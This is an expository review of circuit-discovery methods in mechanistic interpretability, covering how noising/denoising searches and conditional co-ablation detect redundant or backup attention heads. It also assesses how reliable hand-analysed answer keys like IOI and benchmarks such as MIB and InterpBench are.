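Edge recall is an especially poor measure when the aim is to remove the behaviour. If paths A and B each need all three of their edges, cutting one edge in each path removes the behaviour, even though those two edges have a recall of only 1/3 against the full six-edge key. Cutting all of path A has a recall of 1/2 but achieves nothing, because B still works. The natural way to score the cuts is by whether the behaviour disappears and how much else they damage. Masiak and colleagues checked whether the behaviour disappeared, a test that can accept any of several equivalent circuits.

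A benchmark with planted redundancy can support all three uses if it specifies both paths, the gate that joins them, and how active each path is in the intact model. Users can then choose the score that fits their purpose, whereas a single list of edges fixes that choice in advance.

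## Which methods find redundant components?

In principle, researchers could find redundancy by ablating every combination of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million groups of four. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating all 144 heads one at a time on 48 prompts takes a total of 2.9 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, the pairs would take about three and a half minutes, the triples under three hours and the groups of four about four days.

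Testing all pairs of heads in a small model is therefore practical, but it isn't enough, because turning off only two inputs of a three-input OR gate has no effect. Computing time also rises steeply in larger models. Testing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads once takes three minutes, so testing all pairs would take about a day and all triples about a year. Models have even more edges than heads, and the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small form 528 million pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, testing every combination of N components takes computation on the order of 2^N.

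### Noising and denoising together

Chen and colleagues keep the existing search algorithms but make them look for a circuit that passes two tests at once. Among circuits of a given size, the search minimises

D(clean output, output with only the circuit clean) + D(corrupted output, output with only the circuit corrupted),

where D is the KL divergence. Noising searches already minimise the first term. In the second, the circuit's edges carry corrupted values and all other edges carry clean ones, and the output should still match the corrupted run. A circuit that leaves out one input of an OR gate does badly on the second term, because the omitted input stays clean and keeps the gate on.

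In this version, ACDC adds the two changes in divergence from cutting an edge and compares the sum with its threshold. EAP adds a second estimate that uses the gradient at the corrupted input. For Edge Pruning, the gradients of the two terms can interfere with each other, so Chen and colleagues trained a set of masks for each term and averaged the two sets. The extra work at most doubles the running time.

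In the toy gates, an OR or AND input scores 1 in only one of EAP's two estimates, while an equally strong ADDER input scores 1 in both. When the estimates are added and only the top k edges are kept, EAP will therefore drop redundant inputs before additive ones. In GPT-2 small, OR edges did make up a smaller share of the circuits from EAP and Edge Pruning than of those from ACDC.

### Telling the gates apart

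Chen and colleagues also run noising and denoising separately and compare the two circuits to label each edge:

- AND, if only noising finds it;
- OR, if only denoising finds it;
- ADDER, if both find it.

With EAP, this rule labels the toy gates correctly, because noising finds no OR inputs and denoising finds no AND inputs. With ACDC, the rule makes mistakes. If ACDC tries head 1 first, the results are:

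| Toy gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds | Label of head 1 | Label of head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both heads | head 2 | AND | ADDER |
| OR | head 2 | both heads | OR | ADDER |
| ADDER | both heads | both heads | ADDER | ADDER |

The two circuits together contain every input, but one input of the AND gate and one of the OR gate get the wrong label.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it can include weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the rule labels them AND. Chen and colleagues looked for the size ratio at which edges behaved most like their labels. The best noising circuit was only 3–12% larger than the denoising one, depending on the method and task, so they used equal sizes.

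To check the labels on IOI, they ablated one or two edges that feed the same component and measured how much effect that component still had on the output:

| Label | Both edges intact | One edge ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02–0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32–0.36 | 0 |

GPT-2 small therefore contains edges that behave much like each gate. The OR edges into a component mostly came from heads with the same function, such as heads that detect the repeated name, while the AND edges usually came from heads with different functions.

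### Results on three tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on IOI, on greater-than and on a grammar task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". The table gives the model's accuracy on IOI after removal of the circuit, so lower values mean a more complete circuit:

| Search algorithm | Edges in circuit | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
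| ACDC | 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| EAP | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EAP | 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Edge Pruning | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The combined circuits are more complete than the noising circuits, but this was likely in advance because the second term of the search objective corrupts the circuit and leaves the rest of the model clean, as the removal test does. The improvement therefore shows that the search optimised its objective, but is weaker evidence that it recovered the OR gates. Denoising alone also produces most of the gain.

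Noising is still worth keeping because circuits found by denoising alone were clearly less faithful. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones, except with EAP, where they were more faithful because EAP's noising version misses OR gates altogether. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues conceded that this similarity in faithfulness made it hard to show directly that the combined circuits were better.

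The paper also compares 30 circuits per method, generated from different random seeds, by counting the edges on which each pair differed. On IOI, with 1,000 edges, noising circuits differed on more edges than combined circuits, by 22 for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. The other two tasks gave similar results. This fits the idea that noising picks an arbitrary input of each OR gate. However, the paper gives only these differences, so we can't tell what share of the variation disappeared. For Edge Pruning, averaging any two sets of masks might reduce the variation, even if neither came from denoising.

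A small experiment on harmful answers suggests a practical use. The model initially reproduced a set of harmful responses with 93% accuracy. Removing EAP's circuit reduced accuracy to 29%, removing Edge Pruning's reduced it to 31%, and removing the combined method's reduced it to 13%. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the removals damaged the model's other abilities.

### Removing the known heads first

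Combining noising and denoising can't find a backup that is silent in both runs. Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, instead starts from a primary set S that the researcher supplies, such as the three name movers in IOI. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes these steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate component u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
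3. Ablate all of S together to get a new baseline.
4. Ablate each candidate u as well and record the change from the new baseline, δ(u | S).
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)).

E is the size of a change v in the logits, averaged over the prompts. It is the variance of v under the intact model's output probabilities p:

E(v) = Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ_i p_i v_i.

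Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the output probabilities unchanged, and E is 0 for such a change. Subtracting E(δ(u)) keeps a component from ranking high merely because it matters both before and after S is removed.

The paper proves that some backups can't be found without a step like this. Consider a model with

output = q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone. The backup's activation, b, is 1. Another component, n, also has activation 1, but nothing reads it. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so the backup has a gradient of zero and ablating it changes nothing. The same holds for n. Any score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore treat the two alike. With q at 0, ablating the backup takes the output from 1 to 0, and ablating n still changes nothing.

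The proof concerns measurements of one component at a time. It doesn't exclude clues from the weights or from how components behave together.

A second result explains what the growth in effect measures. The interaction of a group of components is whatever remains of their joint effect after subtracting the separate effects and the interactions of all smaller groups. If I(T) is the interaction of group T, then

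δ(u | S) − δ(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S.

With three primary heads there are seven terms: three pairwise terms for u with one primary head, three for u with two, and one for u with all three. CoAx measures their total without computing each term. For the 141 candidate heads in IOI, it needs 283 runs in addition to the intact run, while computing only the pairwise terms takes 567. The pairwise terms alone rank the backups with an AUC of 0.927, close to CoAx's 0.941, so the higher-order terms add little on this task.

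### How well it recovers the IOI backups

The scores in this table come from GPT-2 small, with the eight documented backups as the answer key. GradDrop is a corrected form of attribution patching.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | intact | 0.650 |
| GradDrop | intact | 0.665 |
| Size of effect | name movers removed | 0.758 |
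| Growth in GradDrop score | both | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect (CoAx) | both | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how the effect is measured, since GradDrop does almost as well as CoAx when it compares the same states. CoAx's result also holds under other ablations, with AUCs of 0.961 for resampling and 0.974 for mean ablation. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but CoAx still scores 0.909 when only heads from those layers are included.

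To test whether any similar damage would expose the backups, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in overall effect on the output. With these sets as S, the average AUC was 0.40, below chance, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

Even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads and six of the top twenty are documented backups. Among scores that treat heads one at a time, the best intact-model score reaches 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers reaches 0.93 without any ablation, though that ranking, too, requires knowing the primary set.

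The researchers then added CoAx's top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They measured incompleteness by removing the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and comparing how much the preference for the correct name changed in each. The gap between the two changes fell from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas it was 0.50 with eight random heads. But ranking heads by their effect after the removal lowered the gap to 0.18, although only one of the eight heads chosen this way was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that the added heads are the right ones.

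In a stricter test, the researchers compared removing the name movers and CoAx's eight heads with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit difference between the names was off by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. This is a poor match, since removing the documented heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 in total. The output probabilities matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

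CoAx partly repeats the experiment that produced the answer key, because Wang and colleagues also found the backups by removing the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* addresses this with a second key, built without removing any heads. It lists five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. On this key, CoAx scores 0.983 and single ablation scores 0.444. This is good evidence against circularity, but the second key still relies on a human account of what a name mover looks like.

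### Other circuits and models

No other model has documented backups, so the tests beyond IOI use indirect measures. In one test, the researchers ablated a group of heads with a known role, then froze another head at its intact output so that it could not respond. Any further loss of performance measures the repair the frozen head had provided. They did this for four groups of heads, with three prompt forms for each. CoAx scores correlated positively with repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

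The other test covered eight models from six families, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Each method chose ten more heads, and the researchers compared the damage from removing all 14 with the damage from removing the same four plus ten random heads. Removing CoAx's choices did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, by an average factor of 6.7 across families. GradDrop averaged 6.9 without using the damaged model. Excluding one model, Qwen2.5-7B, lowers the averages to about 3.6 for CoAx and 3.8 for GradDrop.

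This test gives no sign that CoAx's comparison of two states helps outside GPT-2 small. It also doesn't isolate how well a method finds backups, because removing heads that were important from the start causes damage too.

### Correcting the gradients

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces GradDrop and examines why attribution patching overlooks components. One reason is that a head's effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a head's direct effect on the output is 1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01.

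GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which amounts to holding that layer's output fixed. In a model with L layers, this gives L estimates, I_1 to I_L, for each component, and the score is

(|I_1| + … + |I_L|)/(L − 1).

GradDrop can reveal a primary component that a backup hides, because the component's direct effect shows up when GradDrop blocks the layer that compensates. But like EAP, it gives a score of zero to a backup that is inactive on both prompts and to the inputs of a saturated OR gate.

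Kramár and colleagues designed GradDrop to help estimate the effect of patching one component at a time, not to find backups, and thought it would probably offset later compensation "to some degree". Another of their tools may be more useful for finding redundancy, though they did not use it for that. It patches random subsets of components, including each one with probability p, and compares the average result with and without a given component. They treat the influence of interactions as a small bias, but this influence is what makes the inputs to an OR gate detectable. Patching one input matters only when the other is also in the subset, so each input scores p times the joint effect instead of 0. The same calculation holds for a dormant backup, and the researcher needn't supply a primary set. However, the score shrinks quickly as the number of duplicates grows. If p is 0.1, each of three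 duplicates scores only 1% of the joint effect.

A different correction concerns redundancy inside a single attention head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions carrying the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If an experimenter removes the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second and the output is still 1. Only removing both changes the output. The gradient for the attention score a_j is

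∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k),

where s is the attention weight and g is the gradient for that weight. Here the gradient is zero for the first position, because the only other position with any weight has the same g.

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which flattens the attention weights by recomputing them at a higher temperature during the backward pass. If the weights became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first position would be 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08. GIM also holds the normalisation factor fixed, which removes rescaling, and corrects for double counting where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. They report the best results on the circuit-discovery part of MIB, but MIB measures faithfulness, so this doesn't show that GIM's circuits are more complete. GIM also doesn't address the case where two separate heads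 feed a saturated MLP.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a reliability score that flags doubtful estimates and a second-order correction for the flagged heads. These should make estimates of single-head effects more accurate, but they won't help find a redundant head whose true individual effect is zero.

### What each method can detect

In principle, the methods cover different forms of redundancy:

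| Method | Duplicates that are all active | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating all pairs | yes, if there are only two | yes, if it backs up a single component |
| Noising plus denoising | yes | no |
| CoAx | yes, if S contains the other duplicates | yes, if S contains what it backs up |
| GradDrop | no | no, but it can reveal the component that the backup hides |
| GIM | only between positions within one attention head | no |

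CoAx can also separate backups from opposing components, which get negative scores because their effects shrink once the signal they oppose is gone.

Neither the combined search nor CoAx appears to have been tested on redundancy planted in a full transformer. Chen and colleagues used only the one-layer toy gates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* adds a simulation with 100 backups and 100 inert components, where CoAx reached an AUC of 0.90. But the researchers used no network in the simulation. They generated the effects directly and made the backups' effects grow about tenfold after the primary components were removed. The simulation therefore tests how well the score works under noise, not whether ablation would expose a backup in a real model.

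The two methods could work in sequence. On the toy models, an edge-by-edge noising search finds one input of an OR gate, or the component that a dormant backup protects, and CoAx could then use that component as its primary set. How well this would work in a larger model depends on the first step's errors. On IOI, an incomplete primary set did little harm, since CoAx reached an AUC of 0.94 with a single name mover. Including unrelated heads did more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

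## What does success on a few hand-analysed circuits establish?

CoAx's best evidence comes from a single circuit, IOI, and researchers have tested most other circuit-discovery methods on only a few more. How much those tests establish depends on the quality of the hand-analysed circuits used as answer keys and on how well these few tasks represent other tasks.

### How good are the answer keys?

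Conmy and colleagues ran the three hand-made reference circuits on their own, with corrupted activations everywhere else. None fully reproduced the model:

| Reference circuit | Edges | Measure | Circuit | Full model | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | logit difference | 3.24 | 4.11 | 0.44 |
| Greater-than | 262 | probability of valid years minus invalid ones | 72% | 84% | 0.078 |
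| Docstring | 37 | logit difference | −1.6 | 0.48 | 1.1 |

The negative score means that the docstring circuit by itself prefers a wrong variable name on average. The circuit therefore can't do the task alone, although it serves as the reference for scoring interpretability methods on that task.

Part of the problem is that the original analysts had mostly identified heads, and Conmy and colleagues had to turn those into edges. For IOI, wherever the published diagram linked two groups of heads, they connected every head in one group to every head in the other. For greater-than, including all the early-layer connections in the published circuit would have more than doubled its size, so they kept only those from early MLPs. The docstring analysts had suggested which edges mattered but had no software to test them.

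The docstring results show what such a key does to the scoring. ACDC returned circuits of different sizes, depending on its settings:

| Docstring circuit | Edges | Logit difference | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 37 | −1.6 | 1 |
| ACDC, small | 34 | −1.7 | 1 |
| ACDC, medium | 98 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| ACDC, large | 258 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The last column follows from the size of the key, because at most 37 of the 98 edges can be in the key. The small circuit closely resembles the key and fails at the task as badly as the key does. The two circuits that can do the task necessarily have poor precision.

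A method can succeed at finding a circuit's main components and still miss most of its edges. For the greater-than task, Conmy and colleagues highlighted a run in which ACDC found all five types of component and selected 68 edges, all of them in the hand-analysed circuit. Those 68 edges made up only 26% of the edges in that circuit.

If the key lacks a real backup, a method loses marks for finding it. Suppose a behaviour runs through a main path with ten edges and a backup path with four, and the analysts found only the main path:

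| Method returns | Precision and recall, incomplete key | Precision and recall, complete key |
|---|---|---|
| Main path only | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.71 |
| Both paths | 0.71 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The incomplete key ranks the two methods the wrong way round.

On the docstring circuit, ACDC returned head 1.0, which was missing from the analysts' original list. They later added it because it improved performance. On IOI, ACDC with a low threshold returned heads 9.2 and 11.11, which count as errors because Wang and colleagues don't list them.

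The components missing from a hand-analysed circuit are also unlikely to be random. Analysts who ablate one component at a time will tend to miss the same redundant components as an algorithm that does so, and missing them then doesn't lower the algorithm's score. The IOI circuit is less prone to this problem than most, because Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and then searched the model again.

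### Testing the circuits themselves

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined the reference circuits instead of the search methods. Besides the two compiled circuits, IOI and greater-than, it covered docstring and a circuit for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) in a small transformer. The results on its three strict tests were:

| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-than |
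|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit and model outperform each other equally often | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Model without the circuit is unrelated to the intact model | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| No edge is unnecessary | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test detected no discrepancy. The study did not measure how often these tests miss a real one.

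The four natural circuits still did much better than random ones. IOI and greater-than were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. The analysts had clearly found real structure in the model, though they had not identified exactly which parts belonged to it.

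Deleting about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit caused little loss of faithfulness. The study treats such edges as unnecessary. Some may be, but the study didn't first disable possible duplicates, so a circuit that correctly included both inputs of an OR gate would also fail this test.

### Five successes in five

Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as having rediscovered the circuits for five behaviours: IOI, greater-than, docstring and the two compiled programs. Suppose for the moment that these were independent random draws from all the tasks of interest, and that the method succeeds on a share p of those tasks. The chance of n successes in n attempts is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so

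p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes, with no failures | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 36 | 92% |
| 86 | 97% |

A method that fails on almost half of all tasks could therefore still succeed on all five. Success on all 86 InterpBench models would look like far stronger evidence.

However, neither set of tasks is a random sample. Researchers choose behaviours with a clear right answer because the circuits are easier to interpret, and only successful analyses become answer keys. The three natural circuits also come from GPT-2 small and an even smaller model. This selection probably favours tasks on which patching works well, so the success rate on ordinary tasks could be below 55%.

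The InterpBench models have a different bias, since their training removes most redundancy. Many also repeat one another's circuits. At most 36 are different by the count in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, so the bound falls to 92%, and that figure would apply only to other models made in the same way. The natural sample of circuits with documented backup heads contains only IOI, so one success in one attempt gives a lower bound of 5%.

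Tuning weakens the test further, because ACDC's good results on the five tasks came from different choices of ablation and performance measure. When Conmy and colleagues used corrupted activations throughout, with KL divergence for all three language tasks, ACDC's average AUC across the five tasks was about 0.6, compared with about 0.7 for subnetwork probing. They published the results for every setting, but the "five in five" figure doesn't show that ACDC's success depended on the settings.

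A small calculation shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose a weak method has a 30% chance of passing any task with any one setting. With a fixed setting, it passes all five tasks 0.2% of the time. If its inventors can try four settings on each task and keep the best, the chance of passing a task rises to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%, and the chance of passing all five rises to 25%. (This assumes that the settings succeed or fail independently. Real ones are related, so the increase would be smaller.)

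The same thing can happen across a field when each new method must do well on IOI to be published. *MIB* warns that repeated study of the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". Its private test set for IOI uses new names and objects, which protects against memorised prompts but not against methods designed around IOI. Planted models can be overused too, but researchers can generate new ones with their answer keys.

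### The IOI key, used again

A 2026 rerun shows that results can be fragile even on IOI, the best-known circuit. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on GPT-2 small and compared the 15 highest-ranked components from each with a list of 15 known IOI heads. Three of the methods are newer. EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG, adapts the path along which it averages gradients. IBCircuit learns a mask, and CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and tracks both through the model.

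| Method | Faithfulness, rest corrupted | Faithfulness, rest set to zero | Known heads in top 15 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 0.60 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.60 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 0.67 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 0.33 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.13 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

ACDC did little better than chance, since fifteen components drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs would include 1.4 of the known heads on average. Yet in one run by Conmy and colleagues, all nine heads that ACDC returned belonged to the IOI circuit. Seth and colleagues attribute the poor result to their own protocol, which forces ACDC's edges into a fixed number of components.

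CD-T has the highest faithfulness with zeros and the lowest recall. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, which the list of known heads excludes, so the comparison can't show whether CD-T found a neglected part of the mechanism or wrongly included them. The faithfulness scores are also for circuits larger than the 15 components compared, and CD-T may rank some of the known heads below the top 15.

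The answer key omits 11 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues listed, so a method that ranked one of those 11 highly would be penalised for including a head that the original analysis had accepted.

### Scoring without a key

*MIB* computes most of its scores without answer keys. Its four kinds of task are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model can do every task.

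Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Let f(k) be the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. The benchmark then computes two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1.

Components that help with the task raise the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher scores are better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit departs from the model in either direction, and 0 is the best score.

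Both areas mostly reflect performance on large circuits. Suppose a method's circuits fail completely with up to 5% of the edges and work perfectly from 10% upwards. Its CMD would be only about 0.07, even though it fails at the size of the IOI key, which contains 3% of GPT-2 small's edges. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method finds small circuits.

These are some of the 2025 baseline results for IOI. The benchmark also includes one planted IOI model with a known circuit, which it scores by AUC:

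| Method | Planted model, AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen, CMD | Gemma, CMD | Llama, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

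The information flow routes method, which connects components whose outputs and inputs are similar, performs as well as EAP-IG on the planted model but worse than random on Gemma and Llama. Patching each edge separately is the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted model.

The planted column measures agreement with a key, while the others measure faithfulness, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that planted results don't transfer. The two measures can diverge even within a single set of models, as they did for edge-wise probing on InterpBench. The slow patching method also ran on fewer examples, and there is only one planted model.

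The benchmark gives clearer evidence about the choice of tasks. It includes IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and multiple-choice and science questions because they had not. On Llama, EAP-IG's CMD was 0.01 for IOI and 0.00 for arithmetic, but 0.14 for the multiple-choice questions, 0.11 for the easier science questions and 0.22 for the harder ones. No other method scored below 0.09 on any of those three. The newer tasks may be harder, but results on the well-studied ones were clearly too optimistic a guide to results elsewhere.

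Combining methods worked well in the 2025 competition built on the benchmark, and it can be simple. For each edge, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from different methods or took the highest or lowest.

Researchers can also test for false discoveries without knowing the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small model so that it no longer had a circuit for induction, then ran the search methods on it. Head importance scoring and subnetwork probing could still partly reproduce induction when they replaced activations with zeros, which suggests that they can assemble circuits that the model doesn't use.

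### Does faithfulness choose the better circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared natural and planted references directly. They used four hand-analysed circuits (IOI, greater-than, docstring and one that completes acronyms) and ten from InterpBench. For each circuit, they measured two things:

- faithfulness on 100 prompts, as the KL divergence from the full model;
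- agreement on 100 other prompts, as the share of answers that match the full model's (for greater-than, the share of years that are valid).

They then took pairs of circuits of the same size. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness has the worse agreement.

The reference circuits varied in how often they matched the model's answers. All ten planted circuits matched at least 97% of the time. Among the hand-analysed circuits, IOI matched 99% of the time and acronyms 88%, but the 24-edge version of docstring used here matched only 34%. Greater-than gave a valid year 99.7% of the time.

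In one experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped between one component and 75% of each reference circuit for components from outside it. In another, they ran four search methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method returned. The second experiment produced these misranking rates when they used corrupted activations for both measures:

| Search method | Hand-analysed tasks | InterpBench tasks |
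|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Subnetwork probing, edge-wise | 13.2% | 16.2% |
| All four | 18.0% | 8.7% |

When they measured faithfulness with zeros instead, the overall rates rose to 41.2% and 28.9%.

Ranking circuits by faithfulness thus favoured the worse one about twice as often on natural models as on planted ones, which suggests that planted models make evaluation look easier than it is. But the two sets differ in their tasks, models and candidate circuits, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Ties also lower the misranking rate on InterpBench, because pairs with equal agreement count in the total but can't be misranked. EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100% agreement on seven of the ten InterpBench tasks. With edge-wise probing, misranking was instead more common on InterpBench.

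Many of the misrankings are also minor. In the swapping experiment with corrupted activations, the median loss of agreement on the hand-analysed tasks was one percentage point. For IOI, that is three answers out of 300, which could easily be chance. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least five points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered inputs a circuit receives when everything outside it is replaced. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections per pair. For 96 pairs, they found a selection that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This supports their explanation, though a restored signal may also supply information the circuit could not compute by itself.

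The planted models also show a limit of the agreement measure. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits EAP-IG found had average agreement at least as high as the known circuit's. Both measures concern outputs, so neither can establish that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses. Researchers studying a natural model would have no known circuit for comparison and might take the near-perfect agreement as proof that they had found the mechanism.

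### Real models or certain answers?

The main argument for hand-analysed circuits is that they come from models that nobody designed for the test. These models have the features of ordinary trained models, including layer normalisation and components that serve several functions. They can also contain mechanisms that a designer of planted tests wouldn't think to include. Before Wang and colleagues analysed IOI, for example, a designer would have had little reason to add attention heads that make the right answer less likely. Geng and colleagues also consider natural models the more direct test of whether an evaluation problem matters in practice.

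The argument for planted circuits is that researchers can resolve disagreements about which components belong to the circuit. If a method returns an unexpected head in GPT-2 small, they have to start a new investigation that will use much the same ablations as before. With a planted model, they can check how the model was made. They can also vary one property at a time, such as how active a backup is, which they can't do with the only natural example.

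It is still unclear whether results from models with planted redundancy transfer to ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues found that their trained models respond to ablation much more like ordinary networks than compiled models do, but they showed this only for small models on simple tasks. The benchmark scores and misranking rates don't separate the effect of planting from differences in model size, task and measure.

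If the circuit a method finds closely matches one found by hand, this supports the claim that the method can automate much of what human analysts did on that task. A poor match shows little until someone has ablated the disputed components, alone and together. High faithfulness on a natural model shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour under the chosen ablation, but other circuits may do so equally well.

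Success on a planted model shows that a method can find that kind of mechanism in that kind of network. As with compiled models, a failure is more informative than a success if its cause isn't specific to the test model. For example, if a method misses an input of a planted OR gate because it tests each edge with the other input intact, it will also miss that input in a larger model that contains the same gate.
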